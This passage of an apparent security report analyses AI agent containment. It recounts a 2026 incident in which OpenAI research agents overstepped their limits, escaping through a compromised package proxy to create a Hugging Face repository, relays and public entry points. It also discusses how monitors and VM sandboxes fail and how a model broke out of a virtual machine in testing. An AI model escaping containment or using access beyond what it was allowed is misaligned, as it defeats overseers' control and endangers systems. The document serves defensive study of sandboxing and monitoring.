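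Both rules are easy to apply, but they mainly address outsiders who manipulate an agent through its input. OpenAI's agents overstepped in July without any outside attacker. An operator who counted their abilities at the start might have recorded no outside communication, but the agents gained it during the run, along with exposure to untrusted content. The count stays accurate only if barriers prevent the agent from gaining new abilities.

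NVIDIA's guidance treats three controls as mandatory: limits on network traffic, a ban on writing outside the agent's folder, and a ban on changing configuration files anywhere. The operating system, not the application, has to enforce the limits on writing. NVIDIA also strongly recommends virtualisation and keeping secrets away from the agent. This ranking fits the photo service example, where the network and the permissions determined most of what the agent could reach.

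An operator can use the simpler rules to spot a dangerous design early, then use the map to see where the abilities come from. Counting abilities wouldn't reveal that the package proxy also supplies the production machines.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI began with emergency measures. On 20 July, it required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a small virtual machine and at first blocked all outgoing network access. It also added controls to stop anyone creating new public entry points like those its agents had set up the day before.

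Its longer-term plan, published in August, assumes that an attacker may compromise any single workload, service or machine. The plan had three main parts for risky or untrusted code, some of them still in progress:

- The code has to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine.
- Two separate layers control its network access, one at the sandbox and the other in the wider cluster.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that the code can still contact.

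The work on shared services addresses the July escape most directly, because the agents got out through Artifactory, the shared package server. A stronger virtual machine with the same link to that server would have left that route open.

The two network layers could still fail together if one administrator account controlled both. OpenAI plans to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits, which should make that less likely.

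OpenAI no longer allows high-risk workloads to access the internet, even indirectly, except through a caching service for particular tasks. That service deserves scrutiny too, because on 26 May agents used an earlier version of it to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay to other websites. OpenAI now allows live fetching only case by case, and only for other research workloads.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions. The safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This gives staff a default for the kind of decision that on-call responders got wrong in June. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate after the event, knowing what to look for,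 so the monitor may do less well on an unfamiliar attack.

### Poor sandboxes or stronger models?

People disagree about whether incidents like the one in July happen because operators build sandboxes badly or because models can now defeat ordinary ones. In *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion article, the chief executive of the software company Coder blames the sandboxes and argues that the incident would have gone very differently with proper configuration.

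To support this, he scores OpenAI's environment with the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a draft standard from March 2026. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, such as files, network and credentials, and rates each from 0 (no enforcement) to 4 (the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox). He gives the network a 2, because everything depended on one proxy, and credentials a 0 or 1.

The scores are rough because public information was too thin to rate several layers, and the credential score rests partly on how the agents moved through Hugging Face, which was outside OpenAI's sandbox. Coder also sells software for running agents. But his point about the proxy is sound. If the proxy had been able to contact only a few package registries, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face through it, even after taking it over.

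The other side cites tests of standard isolation. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber model defeated an ordinary virtual machine on a researcher's own computer three times, the third time after the researcher had updated the relevant software. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quoted the result and said that containing an agent this way "won't work".

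That conclusion is too broad. The security firm's count of three includes an attempt that crashed the host without giving the agent control. The researcher had told the model to escape, and the computer ran an older version of Linux with some hardware defences switched off. More importantly, the same model failed to escape from Firecracker, although it crashed the machine and might have succeeded with more time. The experiment is good evidence against trusting a general-purpose virtual machine to contain a highly capable agent, but it also shows that the sandbox's design matters.

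The July escape happened because the agents had the skill to find an unknown flaw in the package server and OpenAI had connected that server to the internet. Removing either cause would have closed that route, but an operator can change a server's connections in an afternoon and has much less control over what the next model can do.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, notes that in most of the 2026 cases it reviewed, the agent used network access it already had, either deliberately or by mistake. Such incidents don't test the strength of a sandbox, and poor design explains them better than exceptional skill. As models improve, though, operators will have less room for error.

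### Cyber thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework

Some AI developers publish frameworks that require extra safeguards when a model becomes capable enough to cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two such capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

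Neither OpenAI's High level nor its Critical level depends on whether a model can run code. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High as the ability either to develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using zero-days or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial systems. Zero-days are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. According to OpenAI, one way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.

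Code execution enters these definitions indirectly, since a successful remote attack often ends with the attacker running code. But the thresholds measure what a model can achieve against someone else's defences, whatever tools its operator gives it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the risk even more clearly by its results. Its criteria include whether a model makes large-scale, sophisticated attacks much easier for malicious people to carry out.

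This is a sensible way to set a threshold for models because nearly every coding agent can run code. A threshold based on that ability alone would group a model that tidies spreadsheets with one that can break into a power company.

The thresholds are much less useful for judging a particular installation. A model well below High could use the photo service's original cloud key to delete every customer's pictures, because the key already permits it. Other links on the map become more dangerous with a more capable model. For example, if the agent can reach the package proxy but has no password for its administrative functions, a weak model may never get further, but one that can find zero-days might take over the proxy.
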